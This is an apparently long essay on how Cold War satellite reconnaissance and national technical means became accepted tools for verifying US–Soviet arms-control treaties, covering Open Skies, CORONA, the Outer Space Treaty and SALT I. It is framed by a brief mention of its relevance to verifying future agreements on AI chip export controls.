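# How Cold War spying became agreed arms-control verification, and what that implies for AI chip controls

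## What verification requires, and why spying seemed unfit for it

Arms-control verification means judging whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, using evidence and an agreed reading of the rules. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the main parties for much of the time. They watched each other with satellites and seismographs in the 1950s and 1960s, and Moscow at first condemned American satellite photography as espionage. In 1972 the two governments signed agreements that limited missiles and missile defences, and in which they promised not to interfere with the equipment each would use to check on the other. In 1996 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty added an international network of sensors, the International Monitoring System.

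People who work on AI policy now cite this history because some hope that chip denial tools could one day help verify an international agreement on AI, much as spy satellites came to serve arms control. These tools are meant to keep the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models from rivals of the United States, above all China. They consist of US export controls and the tracking and enforcement measures that support them, such as checks on a chip's location.

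### Why a promise was not enough

A government that scraps missiles under an agreement is in danger if its rival has secretly kept its own. In *The Faces of Verification* (1977), the RAND analyst Robert Perry observed that an agreement can do without checks if the parties trust each other, or if violations would be so obvious or matter so little that nobody needs to search for them. He thought neither condition held for limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons.

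The US government saw little at stake if a country cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's parties promise little more than to consult one another about suspected violations. According to *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the convention in 1976 on the ground that biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not upset the military balance. But Vice-President George Bush later complained that allegations of cheating persisted partly because the convention had no effective verification.

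The US government did not demand certainty even for nuclear weapons. It has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it expects to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A treaty might meet that standard even if a few hidden missiles could escape detection, but not if a programme large enough to change the outcome of a war could.

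### Evidence and judgment

Monitoring means collecting the evidence used for verification. A satellite monitors a missile field by photographing it. Officials then carry out verification by deciding whether the photographs show more silos than the treaty allows. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, describes verification as a judgment at the political level. In everyday usage, people often don't distinguish between the two terms.

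Evidence can become less clear at several steps between the photograph and the judgment. SIPRI's *Verification*, the opening chapter of the 1985 book, gives an example from SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979. The treaty forbade either side to change a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent, but the available techniques might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Analysts who make a monitoring system more sensitive will get more false alarms, and if they raise the threshold to avoid these, they will miss some real violations. Officials still have to decide what an uncertain measurement means and whether to accuse the other side.

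Verification is harder to separate from spying. SIPRI defines espionage as intelligence work that goes beyond what international law permits, and verification as the lawful intelligence work a state does to establish compliance with a treaty. It concedes that the distinction is much weaker in practice, because it is virtually impossible to build a device that monitors a treaty and picks up nothing else. One agency can use a photograph of a missile base to confirm that the base is within the agreed limits, and another can use it to aim a warhead at the base. Soviet diplomats made this objection for decades, and they were right on the technical point.

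### Three ways of getting evidence

A state can check an agreement with its own intelligence sensors, such as satellites, radars and seismographs. Treaties call sensors used this way national technical means (NTM). SIPRI's chapter *Technology and politics* points out that the treaties that use the phrase never define it. The sensors work from outside the other country's territory, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States and Russia would run them even without a treaty. They pick up whatever can be detected from a distance, whether or not an agreement covers it, and the watched state can do little to limit this except hide things. They mostly cannot detect what is under a roof or inside a nose cone. Perry judged that they could count missile launchers well but could not tell a missile with several warheads from a similar missile with one.

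On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a site where compliance is in question. It needs the host's consent, and so in practice a treaty. Inspectors can settle questions that no satellite can, but they are likely to see much more than what they came to check. Perry pictured Soviet inspectors moving from silo to silo, tipping up nose cones and studying the fittings inside, and doubted that the Americans would have accepted it in the end. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told a US senator that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. But if the host can insist on advance notice, the inspectors may find very little of what it wants to hide.

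A third method is to place an instrument on the rival's territory and leave it there. SIPRI describes seismographs in "black boxes" that would send their readings by satellite to the state or organisation controlling them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear plants do not feed weapons programmes, already had tamper-proof cameras in many facilities. In principle, the host exposes only what the instrument records, and it can learn beforehand what that will be. But the instrument is within the host's reach, and the host might want to falsify its readings. This method is a form of embedded monitoring, which means sensing or reporting by a device inside the rival's territory or equipment. Remote observation, by contrast, means watching the rival's facilities with sensors that the rival does not host.

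Diplomats came to call inspectors "intrusive" and satellites "non-intrusive", a usage that SIPRI finds strange. By that usage, someone could photograph a house from the air, monitor the owner's telephone and post, and question guests as they leave, all without being intrusive, as long as they never set foot on the property. The terms do reflect one real difference, since a state monitored from outside doesn't have to let anyone in. Kokeyev and Androsov, two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, count this as an important merit of national technical means (NTM) in *Verification* (1990), their history of Soviet policy. Their main reservation is that many states own no such sensors and would have to depend on those that do.

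### The deadlock over inspection

Moscow had not always resisted inspectors. Kokeyev and Androsov recall that American instructions from 1926 ruled out inspection by any foreign body, while a Soviet draft treaty of March 1928 provided for on-site inspection where there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating.

After 1945 the two governments first disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would take charge of atomic energy at every stage. The United States would give up its own control gradually, as the new system began to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and leave methods of enforcement for later. According to SIPRI, Americans thought promises without controls were empty,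 while Soviet officials thought monitoring without disarmament amounted to espionage. Moscow also had a less principled reason. Kokeyev and Androsov acknowledge that Soviet proposals of the time had to leave the country free to catch up in atomic research if Washington refused a ban.

The argument had hardly changed by the late 1950s, when the two sides were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American position to quarreling over which mothballs to buy for a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI gives an American reply, that it is prudent to find out whether anything will preserve the skin before shooting the bear. Both positions are sensible, but neither gives the side that holds it a reason to move first.

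The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what the inspectors would look at, and this was probably the harder problem. In 1961 the two governments signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, then told the Soviet side that verification had to cover the weapons each country kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, answered that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was resolutely opposed to control over armaments. Watching a hundred missiles being scrapped reveals little about the rest of the force. To confirm that only two hundred remain, inspectors need access to any place that could hide another one, so they would also learn where the remaining missiles are and what else is at those sites.

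Both sides made offers that they expected the other to refuse. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed that all states disarm completely within four years, after which inspectors could go wherever they liked. Few in the West thought this achievable. Moscow had at times been willing to discuss on-site inspection, although US officials sometimes said it never had. In a tally that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included some intrusive method.

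### Open Skies, 1955

For a few weeks in 1955 an agreement looked possible. On 10 May the Soviet delegation to a United Nations disarmament subcommittee accepted the West's proposed ceilings on armed forces, 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It also offered international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament, to give warning if either side massed its forces for an attack. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said the Soviet Union had reversed its position. A week later he was still welcoming the progress, but Washington had already decided to suspend the talks.

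When President Dwight Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva on 21 July, he proposed instead that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. In his speech, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower argued that no disarmament agreement was sound unless inspection covered every part of it. He admitted that his government had found no way to be certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated. He therefore wanted to test inspection first and to reduce arms only as far as a proven system could check.

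The refusal came the same evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev was polite and said he believed Eisenhower was sincere, but he thought the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that both intelligence services already had, and would leave the weapons where they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. They disagreed about what the other side would do with the pictures, not about what the cameras would record.

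The Soviet objections were milder in public at first. In August Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said that both countries were so large that they could conceal anything from aerial cameras, and that the plan left out bases in other countries. The United States answered the second objection that month by adding overseas bases to the plan. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, offered to consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), an article sympathetic to the plan, said that this stage would never arrive because neither government intended to give up its atomic weapons.

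The same article concedes that Open Skies was an unequal bargain. Anyone could photograph 99 per cent of the United States from a hired private aeroplane, and the author was sure that Soviet agents had. American photography of the Soviet Union was patchy, because reconnaissance aircraft that flew far past the border risked being shot down. SIPRI, drawing on declassified documents, reports that in 1955 the United States had the weapons for a nuclear strike against Soviet forces, and that its main obstacle was a lack of accurate targets. American leaders did fear a surprise attack, so the Open Skies offer could have been sincere, even though the flights would also have helped supply those targets.

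Kokeyev and Androsov defend the refusal on this ground, but only for the years when the United States had far more weapons. They write that caution made sense then and became an anachronism once the two sides reached parity around 1970. They were writing for a government that had recently accepted inspectors and had reason to criticize its predecessors, but their argument is still plausible. An adversary with a map of a country's bases is much more dangerous if that country could not strike back after losing them.

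A better inspection scheme probably would not have rescued the talks. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American papers that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. In game theory terms, the two governments were playing Deadlock rather than Prisoners' Dilemma. Reliable monitoring can make a bargain possible in a Prisoners' Dilemma, where both players would gain from one but each is tempted to cheat. It cannot help in Deadlock, where at least one player prefers no bargain. If Evangelista is right, the 1955 quarrel over inspection was partly a cover for a decision Washington had already made on other grounds.

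### Seismographs and satellites

While the diplomats argued, both countries were building instruments they could use without the other's permission. A seismograph in one country can record the waves that an underground nuclear explosion in another sends through the earth, and the testing state cannot stop those waves at its border. But earthquakes send out waves too, and a trained seismologist has to tell the two apart. Some events always remained in doubt, and at first the United States demanded the right to send inspectors to any of them.

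The United States first photographed the Soviet Union from high-flying aircraft such as the U-2. In 1960 it began using satellites, starting with the CORONA programme. A photographic satellite's orbit crosses national borders, and its operators choose what it photographs. Cloud and darkness limit what it can photograph, and it may be elsewhere when something important happens. In 1977 Perry still thought that aircraft allowed to fly anywhere would be harder to deceive than satellites. But satellites did help the United States plan nuclear attacks, as Khrushchev had feared Open Skies would. SIPRI ranks satellite photographs and signal intercepts as the most important source of data for American nuclear targeting.

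## Reconnaissance satellites from Soviet protest to tolerance, 1960 to 1967

In August 1960 a Soviet court sentenced an American pilot to ten years for photographing the country from the air. The two governments then argued at the United Nations over whether photography from orbit was espionage. In May 1964 Khrushchev said he would be delighted to exchange satellite photographs with President Lyndon Johnson. The governments never settled the dispute, and no treaty of the period declared photography from orbit lawful.

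### The U-2 and the first CORONA film

Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from its first flights over the country, but for nearly four years neither fighters nor missiles could reach it. In April 1960 Eisenhower wanted to stop the flights before a summit in Paris. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) reports that the CIA asked for one more, bad weather delayed it, and Eisenhower allowed it no later than 1 May. A Soviet missile shot the plane down that day. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived, and Khrushchev went to Paris demanding an apology.

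The French president, Charles de Gaulle, told Khrushchev that he was making too much of it. Soviet satellites were crossing France without permission, de Gaulle said, and he had no idea what was in them. Khrushchev answered that he minded only manned craft over the Soviet Union. Whatever "doesn't have men in it doesn't bother me", he said. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

The CIA had been trying for more than a year to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, under cover of a supposedly scientific programme called DISCOVERER. The first twelve missions failed and the thirteenth took no pictures. On 19 August an Air Force cargo plane caught the fourteenth mission's film capsule in mid-air as it parachuted down. The next day's *New York Times* reported the catch and Powers's sentence side by side on its front page, without connecting the two. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance,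 1958-1976* (Richelson 2007) notes that this one-day mission yielded more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights.

CORONA's panoramic camera exposed a long roll of film, which the satellite dropped to earth in a re-entry capsule. Returning the film avoided the loss of quality that came with radio transmission. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, put CORONA's resolution at 10 to 20 feet. The NRO (1965) reported that 47 successful flights had by then covered almost 400 million square miles of the Soviet bloc and China, so they had photographed the same ground many times.

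That was sharp enough to find airfields, shipyards and missile launch complexes, which are large and take a long time to build. In February 1960 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States in 1961. By 1962, after many CORONA flights, American intelligence agencies had found six, according to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023).

CORONA could not detect a missile launch or see through cloud, which covered Cuba when one satellite went up to photograph the island in September 1962. Its photographs also lacked the detail needed to measure a missile and work out what it could do. Eisenhower approved a second satellite, GAMBIT, in 1960 to supply that detail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, intelligence officials wanted GAMBIT to locate suspected missile sites, provide fuller descriptions of the missiles, and show their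 technical characteristics. By January 1964 GAMBIT was in service, taking more detailed photographs of what CORONA found in its searches of wide areas.

### The Soviet legal case

In 1956, when the United States sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union, Soviet lawyers argued that a state's sovereignty extends upward without limit. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, which passed over other countries without their permission. Gallagher and Steinbruner recount in *Origins of the Rules for Space* that four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn" by establishing the freedom of space.

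American lawyers were not consistent at first either. In May 1958 the State Department's legal adviser, Loftus Becker, told a Senate committee that it would be "perfectly rational" to claim sovereignty up to 10,000 miles, higher than any satellite had yet flown. Colonel Ned Hand, an Air Force officer who had served in the American delegation to the space-law talks since 1963, recounts the testimony in a paper in the files of the NRO (1966). He writes that after Sputnik, Soviet writers needed a theory that would make their own satellite legal and "space espionage" illegal.

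By December 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union had both voted for a General Assembly resolution under which outer space was free for all states to explore and use in conformity with international law, and no state could appropriate it. Moscow could no longer object that American satellites were trespassing, so it objected to what they were doing in space. Soviet delegates submitted a draft declaration of principles to a UN legal subcommittee in Geneva on 6 June 1962 (the date is from the Russian jurist Kolosov, 1997). The second principle of the draft, which is reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962), confirmed that space was free and beyond any claim of sovereignty. The eighth declared that using satellites to collect intelligence in foreign territory was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of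 outer space".

The American law professor Howard Taubenfeld set out the reasoning behind the eighth principle in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963). The Soviet Union held that espionage, though every state practised it, was an international wrong because it interfered in another state's internal affairs, even when done from orbit. Soviet officials also argued that since their country would never start a war, a system for watching it could only serve an attacker. This second argument assumed what it had to prove, but the suspicion behind it was partly correct, because American planners did use satellite photographs to choose targets.

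Senator Albert Gore, who represented the United States in the General Assembly's debate on space law in the autumn of 1962, found the Soviet theory novel. In *Developments in Space Law* (Gore 1964), he compared a satellite to someone who stands outside a country and looks across the border. If that broke the law, he thought, people broke it often and nobody could enforce it. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, gave a fuller American answer in April 1963, saying that observation from space was lawful just as it was from the high seas. He argued that no workable line separated military from civilian observation, because the same kinds of instruments could find forest fires, measure snow for irrigation and reveal preparations for an attack. He concluded that a space activity, military or not, was lawful if it was consistent with the UN Charter and other international obligations.

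The comparison with the sea worked well against an objection about territory, which Moscow had already dropped. It was weaker against an objection about espionage, because a ship offshore can see only a few miles inland, while CORONA could photograph the whole Soviet Union.

### The American policy of July 1962

President John F. Kennedy had asked for a policy before the Soviet draft appeared. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), dated 26 May, he wrote that the current talks on disarmament and outer space raised the question of which uses of space were legitimate, particularly satellite reconnaissance. He addressed it to the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. An interagency group that became known as the NSAM 156 committee drafted recommendations, and the National Security Council (1962) considered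 them on 10 July.

American officials would maintain that outer space is free, "as are the high seas", and would avoid implying that reconnaissance was not a peaceful use of it. In public, they would try to call the satellites "observation" or "photographic" instead of "reconnaissance" satellites. The Council wanted a study of whether officials should occasionally call the Tiros and Nimbus weather satellites "photographic", to help the public get used to the idea. Officials would describe all military launches in the same broad terms, without stating the mission of any single launch, and would reveal nothing about how much the satellites covered or how well they worked.

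The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, a draft of the committee's report, explains the reasoning behind this. It expresses little doubt that Moscow knew about the satellites, though Moscow was probably unsure how good they were. It treats an open American statement as the greater danger, because Soviet leaders would feel compelled "for reasons of prestige" to react strongly. The secrecy was partly meant to let Khrushchev go on ignoring satellites he already knew about.

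Some insiders thought this was a mistake. Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, had argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which he considered the worst possible way to present them. The committee conceded part of the point in its draft, acknowledging that American diplomats risked isolation in the negotiations because they could not explain to friendly governments why they resisted apparently minor proposals about space. The Council's remedy was to inform selected allies and neutral countries orally, so that the Soviet bloc would have no usable evidence of an official admission. The drafters did not think the United States could yet win wide support at the UN for an explicit right to photograph from space.

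They also rejected a fully clandestine programme, with unregistered launches and public denials. The US government had already acknowledged that it was developing reconnaissance satellites, and hiding the launches would have undermined its claim that the programme was legitimate. Secrecy would also have broken with the practice of registering launches at the UN, which it had proposed.

The Council ruled out any ban on reconnaissance satellites. Except in some cases under specific disarmament agreements, the United States would not declare each satellite's purpose or equipment, give general advance notice of launches, or let anyone inspect a satellite beforehand. The committee split over a separate ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Defense Department and the CIA opposed offering one, partly because inspectors looking for bombs might find the reconnaissance programme's cameras. The Arms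 Control and Disarmament Agency thought the danger manageable. Soviet officials had the same worry about inspectors on the ground.

The drafters expected that the Soviet Union might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963, and they doubted that the United States could prevent it from trying. They wanted Moscow to "pay a political price" if it did. The Council therefore told officials to promote the idea that interfering with or attacking another country's space vehicle in peacetime was "inadmissible and illegal". The United States was also working on anti-satellite weapons that could violate this principle, and the Council wanted no public attention for that work and required White House approval for any test. In 1962 non-interference was only an American position, but ten years later the two governments wrote a promise of it into treaties.

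### The demand disappears, 1962 to 1963

In September 1962 the UN committee on outer space reported no agreement on any of the legal proposals, and the argument moved to the General Assembly. On 4 December the Hungarian delegate cited press reports of up to twenty American reconnaissance satellites and accused Washington of trying to keep them secret, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962). He said that if the United States believed it had a right to spy on other countries, it must accept that they could do the same.

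He meant this as a reproach, but American officials were ready to accept it. The NSAM 156 committee's draft had suggested saying that whatever cosmonaut Gherman Titov observed from orbit was peaceful too. Britain objected that several of the Soviet principles were too political for a legal declaration. A newspaper report from that week, Press' *Warning On Military Uses Of Outer Space* (1962), identified the paragraph on intelligence as the main obstacle.

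Soviet delegates presented the clause again in April and May 1963, and their UN ambassador was still asking for a prohibition in September. More than a year of formal demands at the UN does not fit Sislin and Caddell's claim that by 1962 neither superpower significantly protested the other's photographic satellites, though the claim may describe what Khrushchev said in private.

On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles that did not mention espionage from space. According to Hand's paper for the NRO, Moscow also got less than it wanted on other points. It had sought a veto over potentially harmful space activities but got a duty to consult. It had wanted to restrict space to governments, but the declaration allowed private activity under government supervision. It had also wanted a treaty but got a resolution, along with a second one recommending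 that states consider a treaty later. Hand thought this recommendation was perhaps the compromise that won Soviet agreement. Kolosov stresses instead that the declaration included most of the Soviet draft's provisions. Both accounts can be right, since the Soviet Union gave up its clause on intelligence but kept much of the rest of its draft.

An Assembly resolution in October had also helped the negotiations, according to Hand. It called on all states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspecting satellites, so it avoided the problem that had divided the NSAM 156 committee.

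### What Khrushchev said, and what it proves

The Soviet Union had photographic satellites of its own by the summer of 1962. In March its UN delegate had announced a series of launches and described them as scientific. In July Khrushchev told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields, factories and even individual aircraft. He said the photographs did not show what the aircraft were for or what the factories made, and that a country could always conceal essential information. A year later he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that the Soviet Union could photograph the whole United States and that he assumed the Americans were doing the same.

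Khrushchev went further in remarks to the American journalist Drew Pearson in May 1964. He warned that the two countries would clash if American aircraft kept flying over Cuba. Satellites could supply the same information, he said, and each side already had excellent information about the other's bases. He then offered to exchange photographs with Johnson.

These conversations show that Khrushchev knew about the American satellites and did not treat them as a reason for a crisis, but they do not show why his diplomats dropped their demand. The Russian archives on the Soviet programme remain mostly closed, as Muszyński-Sulima notes, so most of the evidence is foreigners' records of what Soviet officials told them. A leader might play down a threat he could not stop, or praise satellites because he wanted the aircraft flights to stop.

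Historians have inferred that Moscow came to value its own satellites more than it feared the American ones. Sislin and Caddell argue that both governments expected to gain more from free access to space than they would lose. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. At the Paris summit in May 1960, before any American reconnaissance satellite had returned a photograph, Khrushchev said the Americans could take as many satellite pictures as they liked. Yet his diplomats kept demanding a ban for more than a year after he had seen Soviet satellite photographs. Thomas Hughes, the head of intelligence at the State Department, guessed in 1964 that Moscow might be withholding public recognition as a bargaining counter. That would explain why Soviet officials said different things in private and in public.

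On 17 June 1964 American officials met to consider whether to reveal their satellite reconnaissance capabilities to the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964), Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed an international organisation to store photographs that both sides submitted. Each country would still run its own satellites and probably choose what to hand over. The CIA disagreed because the Soviet Union had not committed itself to endorsing satellite reconnaissance, and it preferred "the tacit acceptance now prevailing" to risking a hostile reaction to an official disclosure.

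The officials agreed that public acceptance, and possibly legal recognition, would be desirable. But they chose to begin by briefing NATO and Senate committees about the Soviet satellites, not the American ones, and set aside a private approach to Khrushchev. They also recommended publishing a modified version of a RAND study on using satellites to verify arms-control agreements. The United States kept the existence of its own reconnaissance satellites officially secret until 1978.

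### Why aircraft remained unacceptable

Khrushchev's warning about Cuba shows how differently he regarded aircraft and satellites. Eisenhower approved no more U-2 flights over the Soviet Union after May 1960, but American aircraft continued to photograph Cuba because satellites could not replace them there. Khrushchev proposed using satellites instead, and the officials who met in June 1964 wanted someone to prepare an explanation of why that would not work.

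The law on aircraft was already clear, because Article 1 of the 1944 Chicago Convention recognized every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. The Soviet Union did not join the convention until 1970, but it had insisted on the principle throughout. The United States also wanted to keep it. Taubenfeld pointed out that when the United States justified satellites on the grounds that they were outside any state's territory, it implicitly conceded that the same surveillance from inside national airspace was unlawful.

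A government could also enforce the rule, at least once its missiles could fly high enough. An aircraft can go around a country, so a pilot who crosses the border has chosen to, and the defenders cannot be sure whether he is carrying a camera or a bomb. Soviet leaders remembered that German reconnaissance flights had preceded the June 1941 attack that destroyed much of their air force. But a satellite in a near-polar orbit passes over most countries within a few days, whatever its purpose. A state that demanded permission for each crossing would have had to seek permission for its own satellites too, and the Soviet Union had already set the opposite precedent when Sputnik crossed other countries without permission.

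Governments could apply different rules to aircraft and satellites without agreeing on where space began. Lawyers proposed boundaries from 12 miles up to infinity, but governments adopted none of them. Aircraft flew far below the lowest workable orbit, so it was clear which rule applied to a U-2 and which to CORONA.

### What the Outer Space Treaty left out

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty turned the main principles of the 1963 declaration into binding law. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use and, at Brazil's suggestion, requires that this benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. Article II bars states from claiming any part of space. Article III requires states to act in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military uses of the moon and other celestial bodies, and Article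 VII makes launching states liable for damage.

The treaty does not mention reconnaissance. It neither bans the practice, as Moscow had sought in 1962, nor explicitly approves it, as some American officials wanted. Gallagher and Steinbruner nevertheless describe the treaty as the package of obligations that the United States accepted to gain a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries without permission. Their reading relies on both the freedom to use space and the absence of a prohibition. It is a strong reading because the parties had argued over such a prohibition and then left it out. But a Soviet lawyer could still have argued that espionage was a wrong under general international law, which Article III preserves.

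The treaty did not explicitly protect the satellites from attack either. Article IX deals with harmful interference between countries' space activities, but the treaty does not address most anti-satellite weapons, and the Soviet Union began testing an interceptor in 1968. A state that destroyed another's satellite would still have had to justify it under the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. The treaty also left states free to hide their missiles from satellite cameras.

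## National technical means in SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1969 to 1972

In November 1969 American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first series, SALT I, ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no expiry date, limited weapons for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement restricted launchers of long-range missiles for five years. In both, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means (NTM) and not to hide from them the weapons that the agreements limited. The Outer Space Treaty had not explicitly required either.

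### What the agreements counted

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. The treaty also confined new ABM radars near the capital to at most six circles, each no more than three kilometres across (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one defended area per country.

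Sites like these are large, fixed and slow to build, so a satellite camera can find them. The treaty bans mobile land-based systems, as well as systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Perry later said of mobile ICBMs, a similar case, that a total ban might be verifiable where a numerical limit was not. Under a total ban, one photographed launcher proves a violation, and analysts don't have to work out whether they have counted the same launcher twice.

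Early-warning radars can track warheads at great distances, so they might also help direct interceptors. The treaty therefore allowed new ones only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A photograph can show where a radar stands and which way it faces, but not how its operators intend to use it.

The Interim Agreement gives no figure for land-based missiles. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so each government had to rely on its own count of the other's silos for the starting number. The agreement sets ceilings for submarines of 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. To reach those ceilings, each side had to retire an equal number of older launchers.

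The freeze left the Soviet Union with more missiles. The State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the United States had kept 1,054 ICBMs since 1967, while the Soviet force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The United States had more long-range bombers and more warheads, and neither agreement limited bombers or the number of warheads on an offensive missile.

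Photographs could not settle every question, even about silos. In July 1971 American officials were still arguing about whether a silo should count once it looked finished from outside or only once it was operational. The final text largely avoided the problem by letting each side complete the silos it was already building. The two delegations also agreed that neither country would "significantly" enlarge its silos, and on the day of signature they set the limit at 10 to 15 per cent. The agreement forbids converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the delegations did not agree on what made a missile "heavy". The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept.

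### Multiple warheads and film capsules

The agreement left out multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that let one missile attack several targets. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so a ban on testing looked easier to check than a ban on possession. American ground stations, ships and aircraft already intercepted Soviet telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Supporters of a test ban argued that no country would rely on a missile it had only partly tested. Perry thought this argument slightly exaggerated, since both countries had put incompletely tested missiles into service.

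*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, blames Moscow for the failure. According to the notes, the United States wanted to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the on-site inspection its proposal would need. The notes treat deployment as verifiable in the American proposal but unverifiable in the Soviet one, so they are better evidence of how the administration defended the outcome than of why the talks failed. Each proposal also suited the side that made it. The United States was ahead, so a test ban might have kept the Soviet Union behind, while a production ban would have stopped the American programme.

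The US government was also divided over whether to seek a MIRV ban. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, describes a struggle between supporters in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. According to the briefing notes, MIRV was the only offensive programme the United States had under way. Better sensors alone might therefore not have produced a ban.

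American reconnaissance satellites nevertheless posed a technical problem for a possible ban on releasing multiple objects in space. American officials working on verification were considering the ban in October 1969, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified NRO files. A missile with MIRVs releases multiple objects when it sends its warheads toward different targets. But CORONA and GAMBIT satellites each released two film capsules, and HEXAGON, which would replace CORONA, would release four.

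Colonel Lew Allen tried to find a definition that would ban the warheads and spare the capsules. Drag slows a film capsule high in the atmosphere, while a warhead usually keeps most of its speed. The timing also differs, since HEXAGON was to return about one capsule a week. But a country could test re-entry vehicles with a wide range of drag and almost any weight, and it could copy a satellite's timing. Allen concluded that none of the observable features was "sufficiently unique" to support a verifiable ban. A definition broad enough to cover disguised weapons tests would also cover American satellites, and exempting satellites would let disguised tests through.

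The next day Captain John Meceda, another NRO officer, pointed out a related problem. If the United States proposed to challenge any change in Soviet satellite practice, such as an increase in the number of capsules, the first HEXAGON launch would give Moscow grounds for its own challenge. Meceda also thought that a test ban would in practice bind only the United States, because Congress would not pay for secret tests and the Soviet government faced no such restraint.

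Allen had shown that no watertight definition was available, but not that the Soviet Union could have developed a reliable weapon through tests disguised as satellite missions. Such testing would have been slow and awkward, and a government that badly wanted the ban might have accepted the risk.

### An air-defence missile or an ABM

The ABM Treaty had a similar weak point. It would have meant little if either side could turn its air-defence missiles into missile defences, so Article VI forbids giving them that capability or testing them "in an ABM mode". The Americans worried most about the SA-5, a Soviet missile that at first seemed to have some characteristics of an ABM. By the late 1960s intelligence analysts had decided it was built to shoot down aircraft, but some in the US military still argued that the Soviet Union could upgrade it to intercept missiles.

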